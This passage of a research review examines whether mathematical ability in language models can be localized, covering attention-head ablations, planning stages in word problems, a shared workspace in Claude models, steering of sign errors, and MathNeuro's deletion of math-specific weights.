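| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |

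Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points and its score on every other test by less than 3. Performance on word problems is therefore somewhat fragile, but not nearly enough to explain a loss of 40.6 points. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity, which subtracts the loss from removing random heads, is about 0.44 for the five heads.

A model can usually lose many more than five heads without much harm, unless they were chosen because removing them does damage. *Thought Anchors* (2025) selected heads by their attention patterns in a model with 1,920 heads. Removing 128 of the selected heads made no significant difference to accuracy on MATH problems. Removing 512 lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, but removing 512 control heads also lowered it to 37%.

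All four general tests are multiple-choice, so the GSM8K loss could in principle come from damage to the model's ability to write long answers. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on plain arithmetic, which needs no written solution, also fell from 85.3% to 25.1%, so this explanation is very unlikely for that model. Bair and colleagues give no arithmetic scores for the Qwen models, so the same check can't be made for the largest loss in the table, 60.5 points.

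They also don't report how well any model could program without its mathematics heads. This would have been a harder test of selectivity than multiple choice, because a program is a long, exact answer that takes some reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lists for mathematics and programming have no head in common, which is some indirect evidence of separation. But programming was also much less localized in that model, where removing its own top five heads lowered the score by only 11.7 points from 58.4. And when Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers, one at a time, removing certain layers severely reduced performance on both GSM8K and code but did less harm to the model's summaries of news articles.

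### Mathematical skill or the delivery of numbers

Removing only L16H21 and L15H13 from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 35 points, most of the loss from removing all five heads. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that these two heads fetch the first and second numbers of a sum in Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found the same pair using a different method. They altered Llama 3 8B so that the last position could receive information about the numbers only in layers 15 and 16, then removed the heads in those layers one by one, starting with the least important. With 59 of the 64 heads removed, the model still got 95.5% of three-number additions right. Of the five remaining heads, L16H21 attended to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L15H3 to the third.

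Bair and colleagues' transfer tests suggest the same thing. Removing the heads they found with GSM8K lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Removing the heads they found with plain arithmetic lowered the arithmetic score by 67.2 points and the GSM8K score by 37.2, almost as much as removing the heads found with GSM8K itself. They take this as a sign that both tests rely on the same mathematical mechanisms. The results could also have a narrower explanation. A written solution to a word problem contains several small calculations, and a model that can't get the numbers to where it calculates will get many of them wrong, even if it has chosen the right steps. Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong steps or miscalculated.

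In Llama 3.1 8B, then, the experiment mostly found the attention heads that move numbers to where the model adds them. The MLPs do the adding, so Bair and colleagues could not have found it by searching only attention heads. The same limit would apply to harder mathematics. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied model solutions to determinants and integrals that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In all five models they examined closely, MLPs late in the network did most to produce the sign, and no single attention head accounted for it.

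Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama, doesn't fit this explanation. Without its five GSM8K heads, it lost more than two thirds of its score on word problems but only 2 of its 51.7 points on plain arithmetic, and the lists for the two tests share no heads. These heads must do something for word problems other than supply numbers to a sum.

One candidate is copying a result that the model has already written down. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave the same model its own correct solutions to GSM8K problems and asked only for the final answer. Removing the five heads that attended most to the answer in the text cut accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing random sets of five had no effect on average. In 14 of the 21 failures, the model gave double or triple the correct answer, which Liu takes to mean that it could no longer copy the answer and was recalculating it. Nobody has checked whether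 these are the heads that Bair and colleagues found. Copying can also be spread across more heads. In a small Qwen model, removing the top five copying heads had no effect, and accuracy collapsed only after about 17 were removed.

Another possibility is that the five heads look up details in the question. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) disabled such heads in a Mistral model. The model's step-by-step solutions got worse because it missed information in the question and made things up, while its answers without written steps hardly changed.

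The Qwen results are harder to interpret. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which lost the most, four of the five mathematics heads listed are in the first two layers, far earlier than the heads that fetch numbers in Llama. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so these heads might help put the digits back together, but this is a guess. One of them, L0H25, is also on the model's list for rhyming, which suggests that it doesn't serve only mathematics.

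### Heads that many tasks need

The searches for different abilities kept returning a few of the same heads, which Bair and colleagues call universal. They found them in all three Llama models and in two of the Qwen models, in the first or second layer. These are the effects of removing each one from Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Head removed | GSM8K | Plain arithmetic | HumanEval (programming) | HellaSwag (continuing a text) | MMLU | Rhyming |
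|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −2.6 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −85.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −85.3 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence over and over on GSM8K. On one programming test it answered every question with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime, and on HumanEval it printed only backticks. These failures are too broad to be the loss of one particular skill. "Universal" is a slight exaggeration, though, since the model could still find rhymes and list swear words.

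Removing L1H31 destroys arithmetic and leaves MMLU untouched, but it also damages programming and HellaSwag, so the head isn't specific to mathematics. A researcher who used MMLU as the only control would have mistaken it for an almost perfect mathematics head. Bair and colleagues filtered out universal heads, which partly explains the small general losses in their main results.

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that a single head in the first layer was similarly important. Removing it brought accuracy on mathematical problems close to zero, although removing other single heads often did no harm and sometimes helped.

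The function of the universal heads is unclear. L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker that opens every text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help other heads direct their attention there. Many heads attend to this marker when they have nothing useful to fetch. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking all attention to it ruined the model's arithmetic, but attending to it doesn't by itself make a head important. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, and removing those that attended most strongly to the marker consistently had little effect on MMLU. Removing L0H31 also had little effect on MMLU, so its importance for programming needs some other explanation.

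### Whether larger models are more localized

Bair and colleagues argue that mathematical skill is more localized in larger models, perhaps because they have more room for heads to specialize. If so, extracting the skill might get easier as models grow. Their evidence is that removing five heads lowers the scores of larger models by more points. In the Llama family, the 3B and 8B models did lose more points than the 1B model, but they lost practically the same amount as each other. The 1B model also had only 32.9 points to lose. As a share of the intact score, the trend reverses, with the loss falling from 69% in the 1B model to 52% in the 8B model.

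The Qwen models don't show a steady trend on either measure. The loss rises from 31.7 points in the 3B model to 60.5 in the 7B model, then drops to 23.3 in the 14B model, the largest of the six. The 14B result is odd, however, because the model's intact score of 45.8% is well below the 3B model's 63.5%, which probably means that the test setup failed to bring out what it can do. Leaving out the 14B model would give a rising trend in Qwen, but from only two models.

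A better argument for the claim is that five heads are 1% of the attention heads in the smallest models and about 0.3% in the largest. An equal loss would therefore mean that the larger model had concentrated more of its mathematical skill in each of those heads. But six models with such uneven starting scores aren't enough to settle the question.

### Keeping only the mathematics heads

In their summary for a general audience, Bair and colleagues write that five heads "can be responsible for a model's ability to do math". They are more careful in the paper itself, because the model performed poorly when they kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others. They give no figures for this result, but conclude that other critical processing happens elsewhere in the network.

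This result is unsurprising given the universal heads alone. Removing L1H29 is enough to lower the GSM8K score to 1.2%, so a model that keeps only the specialized heads cannot do well.

This result may not conflict with the finding of Nikankin and colleagues that six attention heads, with all the MLPs, reproduce nearly all of Llama 3 8B's performance on addition. In that test, the other heads still supplied their average outputs on arithmetic prompts, and the model had to produce only a single token. Bair and colleagues mostly set heads to zero. Using averages instead made little difference when they removed five heads, since the GSM8K score still fell by 36.3 points. It could matter far more when around a thousand heads are removed at once.

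Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model got every test sum right when the prompt was worded like "The sum of 3 and 4 is", counting only sums that the full model could do. It got at most 2% right when the prompt was a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies.

A fairer extraction would keep the mathematical heads, the universal heads and the heads that read the question, and replace the rest with their stored averages. Choosing those heads is harder than finding five to remove. Bair and colleagues assume additivity only for small changes to the intact model, and removing most of the heads is a very large change. *ProxySPEX* compared methods for choosing which heads to keep in Llama 3.1 8B, using history questions from MMLU, and found that modelling the interactions between heads gave consistently better results than the Lasso. The search also used 5,000 rounds of testing for every three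 layers.

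## Planning the steps of a longer problem

The five heads that Bair and colleagues removed from Llama 3.1 8B mostly carry numbers to the place where the model adds them. To solve a word problem, the model also has to work out which numbers to add. A math-only model would need this planning more than calculation, because a calculator can do the sums. Planning is also harder to locate, because the model can develop a plan over the course of a long written solution, and two different plans can lead to the same answer.

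### Four stages in a word problem

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) looks for planning in the 80-layer model Llama 3.3 70B. One of its examples is a GSM8K problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to say how much she earns. In Qu and Gomes's account, a solver first sets aside the story about Janet and the ducks (schema abstraction). It then works out that the answer has the form (x − y − z) × u (operation planning), puts in 16, 3, 4 and 2 (operand binding), and calculates 18 (computation). Psychologists have described similar steps in people.

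To see whether the model goes through these stages, they used GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, so many problems share a template. They had the model answer without writing steps, and recorded the residual stream at every layer just before the answer. Then they measured how similar the recordings were for pairs of problems, and trained simple classifiers to read names, numbers and answers from them.

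| Stage | Ends at layer | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Classifiers lose the names and objects in the story (accuracy falls from 78% to 53%, about chance) |
| Operation planning | 36 | Problems from different templates become less alike, while those from the same template stay as similar as before |
| Operand binding | 40 | Problems from the same template become less alike, and classifiers can read the numbers (77%) |
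| Computation | 80 | Classifiers can read the final answer (93%) |

A classifier cannot check for the plan itself, because many formulas give the same answer. Qu and Gomes paired problems that differ by one operation. The longer problem had a clause that requires an extra step, and the shorter one had a clause of the same length that requires none. They ran the model on the longer problem but replaced its activations at every token of the question, one layer at a time, with those from the shorter problem. Up to layer 22, this made the longer problem's answer as unlikely as it is for the shorter problem. By layer 36, only 21% of this effect remained, so the model had already taken most of the information it needed about the operations from the question. For pairs that differ only in their numbers, the effect was still 62% at layer 39 and then dropped to 26% at layer 40. The model therefore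 seems to select the operations slightly before it fills in the numbers.

The same order appears in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, although planning ends about 65% of the way through those models, compared with 45% in Llama. The table covers only the 24% of problems that Llama can solve without writing anything down. When Llama writes out its steps, the change at layer 22 still appears, but later changes are harder to see because the text already contains the numbers and the answer.

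### Removing the planning heads

Qu and Gomes found the heads involved in planning by studying mistakes. They added an irrelevant sentence containing a number to each problem, and accuracy with written steps fell from 95% to 78%. A more neutral sentence with the same number lowered it only to 90%. In the failed solutions, they found the point where the model begins a sentence that uses the irrelevant number. For each head, they calculated how much its attention to the irrelevant sentence raised or lowered the score of the next token, which starts the mistake. They found 163 heads in layers 23 to 36 that raised the score by more than a small threshold and 134 that lowered it.

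They then removed these heads while the model worked on ordinary problems it had already solved, and did the same in the two smaller models. The table gives the share of problems each model still got right, with the number of heads removed in brackets.

| Model | Heads that favour the mistake | Heads that oppose it | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% (163) | 47% (134) | 98% (297) |
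| Gemma 2 9B | 0% (134) | 27% (74) | 82% (134) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23% (118) | 0% (122) | 91% (118) |

Removing both sets from Llama left 2%. Two annotators read 60 failed solutions from this experiment and 60 from the one that removed random heads, without knowing which heads were missing. They agreed that the model had chosen wrong operations or left some out in 91% of the first group and 10% of the second. One problem asks how long fog takes to cover a city 42 miles wide if it covers every 3 miles in 398 minutes. Without the random heads, the model planned the calculation correctly but answered 5,570 instead of 5,572. Without the planning heads, it worked out the time per mile correctly and then answered 398. Bair and colleagues scored only final answers, so they could not distinguish planning errors from arithmetic errors.

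There is good evidence that these heads are necessary, but they are not a small part of the model. There are about sixty times as many as in the five-head experiment, roughly 6% of Llama's heads. In Gemma, the 134 heads in the first column are a fifth of the total, and removing that many at random already lowers the score by 18 points.

The random heads also came only from layers outside the planning range, so the comparison can't show whether these particular heads matter or whether losing any 297 heads from layers 23 to 36 would be as bad. Drawing the random set from the other 600 or so heads in those layers would have been a better control.

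Qu and Gomes did not test any other ability with the heads removed, so the experiment gives no evidence that the heads are specific to mathematics. They might be just as necessary for planning a legal argument or a journey. One hint of this comes from questions about family relationships in invented biographies, which take several steps but no calculation. The researchers gave these questions to Llama and trained classifiers on its activations. The classifiers could read the relation words, such as "mother" and "husband", by layer 22. They began to read the names that link one step to the next at layer 39, close to where numbers arrive in word problems. The stages may therefore belong to multi-step questions in general. This evidence is weak because the classifier for names reached only 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and nobody tested whether removing the planning heads also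 makes Llama worse at these questions.

### Layers that matter most for mathematics

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did compare mathematics with another ability, but they removed whole layers. They zeroed each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in turn and tested the models on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Removing the most important layers (23 in Qwen, 15 and 18 in Llama) cut mathematical accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were between 10% and 30%, and no layer stood out.

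The same layers mattered in four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Extra training apparently did not move the important computation to other layers. The same layers also mattered at all five difficulty levels of MATH.

Mathematical problems take several steps, while trivia questions often take one, which complicates the comparison with factual recall. Suppose that removing a layer made each step 30% less likely to succeed. Accuracy would fall by 30% on one-step questions and by 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) on four-step problems. This alone could produce a gap like the one Nepal and colleagues found, even if the layer were no more important for a step in mathematics than for recalling a fact. A fairer comparison would use questions that require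 recalling several facts in sequence.

These layers also seem unlikely to do the planning. Nepal and colleagues print the models' answers to a question that asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still planned the solution correctly. It worked out the pages per minute, divided 120 by this rate and converted the result to hours, but it gave 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also kept to a correct plan but gave 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and 480 ÷ 60 as 96. These are single examples, but in both the model failed at the arithmetic.

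The experiments on simple sums support this. In Llama, layer 15 contains an attention head that retrieves the second number of a sum. At layer 18, removing the MLP alone did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention heads did very little. These results are consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the MLPs from about layer 16 on do the arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. So Llama's "critical layers" for mathematical reasoning may matter mainly because every solution contains sums.

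In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) applied the same layer-by-layer removal to models that also take images. Mathematical problems given as text depended mostly on the last third of the layers, while recognizing things in a picture depended on earlier ones. Visual recognition and reasoning therefore seem to depend on different layers, but the reasoning tests they name are mathematical, so the results don't show whether mathematics is separate from other kinds of reasoning.

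### Finding a part and controlling it

Agarwal and colleagues studied how models choose between a plus and a minus for the next term in a calculation, which is a smaller decision than planning a whole solution. The signs in a determinant calculation follow a fixed pattern, so a wrong one is usually a mistake in following the procedure. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus where the method calls for a plus. They collected 3,253 solutions to determinants and integrals from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, some with one wrong sign and the rest correct. They replayed each solution and subtracted the score of the opposite sign from the score of the sign the model had written. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the task, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

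Removing any one of the candidate attention heads lowered the lead by at most 0.46. The late MLP layers mattered more, but mostly as a group. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the contributions of five such layers from Llama 3.3 70B, the lead fell by 4.25 on determinants and 7.09 on integrals, a larger drop than removing any of 40 random sets of five layers caused. Removing one layer usually did very little, because the others compensated. In Mistral Small and Phi-4, even removing all five had almost no effect.

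They then tried to control the sign by finding a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to writing a minus and subtracting it at the located layers. On new examples of wrong minus signs, the strongest setting changed 13 of 14 in Llama's integrals, but only about 4% in Phi-4 on either task. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all the models. Phi-4's signs were the hardest to change, even though its errors were the most consistently late (97% on determinants and 100% on integrals). About 15 of its layers write the sign, and its median lead on determinants was 17.8, so a subtraction large enough for other models is too small for Phi-4.

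The method works in four of the five models, but even there it doesn't repair mistakes selectively. In Llama's determinants, subtracting the direction also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction represents a minus sign whether or not it is correct, and Agarwal and colleagues found no direction that distinguishes wrong minus signs from correct ones.

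Locating a part and steering the model with it are therefore different results. To locate a part, a researcher has to show that the decision depends on it, or at least passes through it. Steering also requires a change strong enough to outweigh everything else that contributes to the decision, and specific enough to leave correct decisions alone. Someone who wants to extract mathematics doesn't need to steer the model, but the redundancy that makes steering hard would also hide important parts from anyone who tests them one at a time.

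Qu and Gomes also tried to steer the planning heads by doubling their output on problems where the irrelevant sentence had misled the model. Doubling the heads that opposed the mistake fixed 51% of these failures. Doubling the heads that favoured it fixed 33%, even though one would expect this to make things worse, and doubling random heads fixed 19%. A head's direct effect on one token evidently does not reliably predict its effect over a whole solution, and Qu and Gomes warn against using the direct effect to decide which heads cause the failure.

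A located part can also be used in training. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong solutions to the same GSM-Symbolic problem and looked for the token that leads the model to a wrong answer. In their example, a problem about absent pupils, the model has written "6 girls were absent, but", and the next token "the" leads to the right answer while "no" leads to a wrong one. The choice is about how to read the problem and what to do next, since no calculation takes place at this point.

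They then searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that favour the right token when their output is doubled, by minimizing

loss = −(score of right token − score of wrong token) + λ · Σ m

Each head or neuron has its own *m* between 0 and 1, where 1 doubles its output, and the last term penalizes large sets. Finally, they trained only the selected parts. Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic rose by up to 11.4%, and the smallest of these updates changed 1.59% of the heads and neurons. Scores barely changed on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

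These parts can improve a model's mathematics, but they may also serve other tasks. A small update, such as the one Zhang, Wan and colleagues made to 32 heads in LLaMA2-7B, may leave general knowledge intact wherever it is made. Prakash and colleagues trained and tested on the same story templates with different names and numbers, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those stories.

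### A workspace that many tasks share

The main evidence that planning uses general machinery comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. On average over a thousand texts, each direction makes the model more likely to produce its token, either immediately or later in the text. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream. The researchers call these directions a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that specialized brain processes share information through a small common store.

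Intermediate results show up in this workspace even when the model doesn't write them down. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written steps, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers, in the order the calculation requires. The same happens outside mathematics. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it activated the direction for "spider", and swapping that direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions. Many different operations can also use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

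To test which tasks need the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active directions at every token position in a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. The strongest version brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected MMLU, judging whether a text is positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Sonnet's scores on translation, summaries, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GSM8K scores fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, probably because the written steps store the intermediate results.

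The workspace is therefore necessary for much of a model's silent reasoning, but it isn't selective for mathematics, since deleting it also damages sonnet writing and translation. An engineer who wanted to keep silent mathematical reasoning would have to keep the workspace, and with it might keep much of the model's generality. Like the helix for numbers, the workspace isn't a set of heads or neurons that the engineer could cut out.

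This doesn't rule out separate mathematical parts, because specialized heads and neurons could exchange their results through a shared workspace. Numbers may also be a partial exception, since swapping number words worked much less well than swapping countries. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them there in a way their method misses. Small calculations could therefore rely on more specialized parts than planning does.

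Evidence from open models also suggests that mathematics and other abstract reasoning overlap, at least in the layers they use. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave models sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Classifiers trained to recognize the rule in one set of words worked best on the other set when applied to the output of middle layers. On GSM8K, the heads that most strongly combined information from other heads were also mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Removing such heads from Gemma 3 12B lowered reasoning accuracy more than removing random ones. But two tasks can use the same layers without using the same heads, so this is weaker evidence of shared components than the deletions in Claude.

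### Planning a formal proof

Separate planning machinery would be most useful in formal proof, because Lean can check simple arithmetic and the model mainly has to choose the next step. But a search of the preprint literature found no study that removes parts of a model and measures how well it then writes Lean proofs. Most results on where planning is located in a model come from grade-school word problems, and it is unknown whether they apply to formal proof.

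The closest work adds something to the model instead of removing a part of it. In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) used about 7,400 pairs of prompts for steps in Lean proofs, with an explanation in ordinary language in only one prompt of each pair. They averaged the difference between the two prompts in the residual stream and added this average while the model wrote new proofs. InternLM2.5-StepProver's success rate on miniF2F, a set of 244 formally stated competition problems, rose from 48.2% to 66.4%. Two less specialized models gained only 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. On the much harder PutnamBench, StepProver proved 7 of 657 problems, up from 6.

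These gains suggest that informal reasoning helps with formal proof, but they don't show where in the model the skill sits. In a separate comparison on miniF2F, StepProver proved 49.5% of the problems when Kirtania and Iyer made the change in early layers, 50.8% in middle layers and 51.6% in late ones. They conclude that later layers have more influence, but the difference between early and late layers is only about five problems. Anything added to the residual stream in an early layer also reaches all the later ones, so similar gains at every depth could occur whether the model has a planning part almost anywhere or has none.

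## Deleting the weights that matter only for mathematics

Removing a neuron can damage every skill it helps with. But a neuron in Llama 3.2 1B reads the residual stream through 2,048 incoming weights, and an experimenter can delete a few of them while preserving most of the neuron's other functions. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) searched for weights that a model uses for word problems but not for other text. Their method, MathNeuro, finds sets of weights whose removal reduces a model's GSM8K score to nearly zero but harms its general knowledge much less. These weights are scattered throughout the network.

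### Two lists and a subtraction

MathNeuro gives each weight a score for a given kind of text:

score = |weight| × ‖input‖

The first factor is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. The second is the overall strength of the weight's input, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values across all tokens. The input's strength matters because even a large weight contributes almost nothing if its input is always close to zero, and a small weight can contribute a lot if its input is strong. Christ and colleagues sum these scores over as many as several hundred text samples. The formula comes from Wanda, a method for compressing models that deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

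Christ and colleagues use the formula to find the most important weights instead. They rank the weights in each layer twice, once on mathematical problems and once on other text, and take the top K% of each ranking. Then they remove from the mathematics list every weight that is also on the other list. Here are four invented weights with K set to 50%, so that each list has two places:

| Weight | Size | Input, mathematics | Score, mathematics | Input, other text | Score, other text |
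|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The mathematics list contains weights 2 and 1, and the other list contains weights 1 and 3. Weight 1 is on both, so only weight 2 counts as specific to mathematics.

A weight has the same size in both rankings, so the difference between the lists comes entirely from the inputs. Weight 2 qualifies because its input is four times as strong in mathematical text. A high score therefore shows that a weight receives strong input while the model processes a word problem, but not that the model needs the weight to find the answer. Christ and colleagues had to delete the weights to test that.

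### What the models lost

They tested five models with one to eight billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. The mathematical text came from GSM8K, and the other text came from either MMLU or RACE, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension. They set the selected weights to zero, retested each model on 200 GSM8K problems and on both general tests, and repeated this five times with different samples of text. For comparison, they also tried deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights, and deleting every weight on the mathematics list, including those that also mattered for the other text.

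In all five models, deleting the math-specific weights almost eliminated the ability to solve GSM8K problems. It also lowered MMLU and RACE scores, but in most cases by about as much as deleting random weights did. Without the subtraction, the deletion destroyed the MMLU and RACE scores too. Christ and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GSM8K with the harder MATH problems.

Christ and colleagues started with the 15% of weights most important for mathematics and removed those that were also important for other text. In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.5% of the model's weights when the other text was MMLU and 1.8% when it was RACE, and those weights carried nearly all of the GSM8K performance. The subtraction removed more than four fifths of the starting set, so most of the weights important for word problems are also important for ordinary text.

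The selection is stable. With 100 or more samples, two lists drawn from different problems shared about 95% of their weights.

### How much depends on the cut-off

Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the one that worked best for each model, which was 15% for Llama 3.2 1B but only 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the best of eight can make a method look more selective than it is. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on three models and reports the results for every cut-off. The table shows its English results with MMLU as the other text. Each figure is the loss as a share of the intact model's score.

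| K | Llama 3.2 1B: GSM8K | MMLU | Qwen3 4B: GSM8K | MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19.7% | 2.4% | 14.7% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 80.3% | 7.6% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 81.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 90.6% | 6.6% | 79.2% | 3.9% | 94.4% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 92.6% | 12.2% | 96.6% | 6.8% | 99.1% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 91.8% | 27.5% | 98.9% | 9.4% | 98.3% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 91.8% | 13.8% | 95.6% | 7.9% | 92.8% | 9.6% |

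The models lose most of their score on word problems at any cut-off from 0.5% upwards. This loss also requires deleting fewer weights than the figure of 1.5 to 1.8% suggests. A cut-off of 0.1% deletes at most one weight in a thousand, yet it removed about 80% of both Llama models' GSM8K scores.

Selectivity depends more on the cut-off. Llama 3.2 1B loses 27.5% of its MMLU score, falling from 45.8% to about 33%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model loses more than half of its advantage over chance. RACE is a weak control for this model because even the intact version scores only 37.9% on its four-option questions. The evidence for selectivity is much better for Llama 3.1 8B. At a cut-off of 1%, its GSM8K score falls from 76.5% to below 1%, while its MMLU score falls only from 67.9% to about 62%.

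### Whether the weights are specific to mathematics

Deleting random weights is a weak control because most of them have low scores, whereas the weights MathNeuro deletes all rank near the top. If word problems are fragile, deleting almost any set of high-scoring weights could harm performance on them before it harms other skills. The natural check would be to reverse the subtraction and delete the weights that rank highly for reading but not for mathematics. If reading scores then fell sharply while GSM8K scores held steady, the two results together would be a double dissociation. Neither Christ and colleagues nor Shomali and colleagues report this test.

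Christ and colleagues also built the lists from a single word problem and a single piece of other text. Deleting the listed weights still did most of the earlier damage to GSM8K scores, though it lowered MMLU scores more than before. They present this as a sign that the method needs little data, but they also note that lists built from one sample contain many extra weights by chance. A fairly noisy selection of important weights therefore seems to be enough to destroy performance on word problems, which makes fragility harder to dismiss.

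The subtraction is also limited by the text used for it. MMLU and RACE cover general knowledge and reading, so MathNeuro excludes weights that are important for those from the math-specific set. The set can still include weights that the model needs for programming, logic, or text with many numbers. "Math-specific" here means important for word problems and less important for quiz questions or reading passages.

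Translating the problems partly tests whether the weights respond to the mathematics or to the wording. Shomali and colleagues translated the problems and the other text into German, French and Hindi, and made a separate list of weights for each language. The lists overlapped only in part, mostly in the middle layers. If the weights dealt only with mathematics, the language should make little difference, so some of them probably respond to how the problem is written. The overlap was well above chance except in the first and last few layers. But some overlap above chance would be expected anyway, because the size of each weight counts towards its score in every language.

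### What the damaged models write

After the deletion, Llama 3.2 1B could not calculate how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. It got the amount of a gift wrong and then repeated a sentence about her grandparents giving her $15 until it reached its length limit. Such loops could mean that the deletion damaged the model's ability to write long answers.

The printed examples suggest this is not the whole explanation. The same model could still write a coherent paragraph explaining its diagnosis when given a medical question from MMLU. Shomali and colleagues also print short, readable solutions that fail because of the mathematics. On the problem about Janet's ducks, the damaged model set up the wrong calculation, wrote 4 − 3 = 2, and then gave 16 − 3 as 8. In a French problem about sprints, it added 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them, and got 5. But their German example ends in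 a loop, and a few examples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

Multiple-choice mathematics would separate the two explanations better, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Christ and colleagues tested eight tasks that they had not used to select the weights, including MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematical problems. They report that performance fell on the mathematical tasks, but they plot the scores without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the loss remains when the model only has to choose an answer. The likelihood-scored arithmetic that Bair and colleagues used on their five heads would have been a more direct check.

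The other new tasks add less evidence than their number suggests. MATH and EGSM, another set of grade-school problems, both require written solutions. No deletion made any difference on MuTual, where the model picks the next line of a conversation, and Christ and colleagues think the models were guessing all along. A test of how well the models predict Wikipedia text is more useful. Deleting the full mathematics list made these predictions so much worse that the charts omit the result, but they do include the result for deleting only the math-specific weights. The subtraction evidently preserves much of the models' ability to handle ordinary language.

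Scoring can also make a damaged model look better than it is. Shomali and colleagues deleted only about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, using RACE as the other text, and its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to almost 88%. The standard scoring accepts an answer only in the form shown in the prompt's worked examples. In one case, the intact model correctly found that a treasure chest held 595 gems but put the number in the wrong format. The damaged model followed the examples more closely and was marked correct. Under a more lenient rule that looks for the number anywhere in the text, the gain shrank to about four points. Answer format can't explain the large losses, which did not shrink in this way. At a cut-off of 1%, Llama 3.1 8B lost 97.8% of its score even under the lenient rule.

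### Making the weights larger

If the selected weights help with mathematics, strengthening them might improve a model's mathematical performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K scores rose by 4 to 17% of their original value, and MATH scores rose by 5 to 35%, according to the published abstract. Scores on the general tests did not fall. Unlike the method of Prakash and colleagues, this requires no further training.

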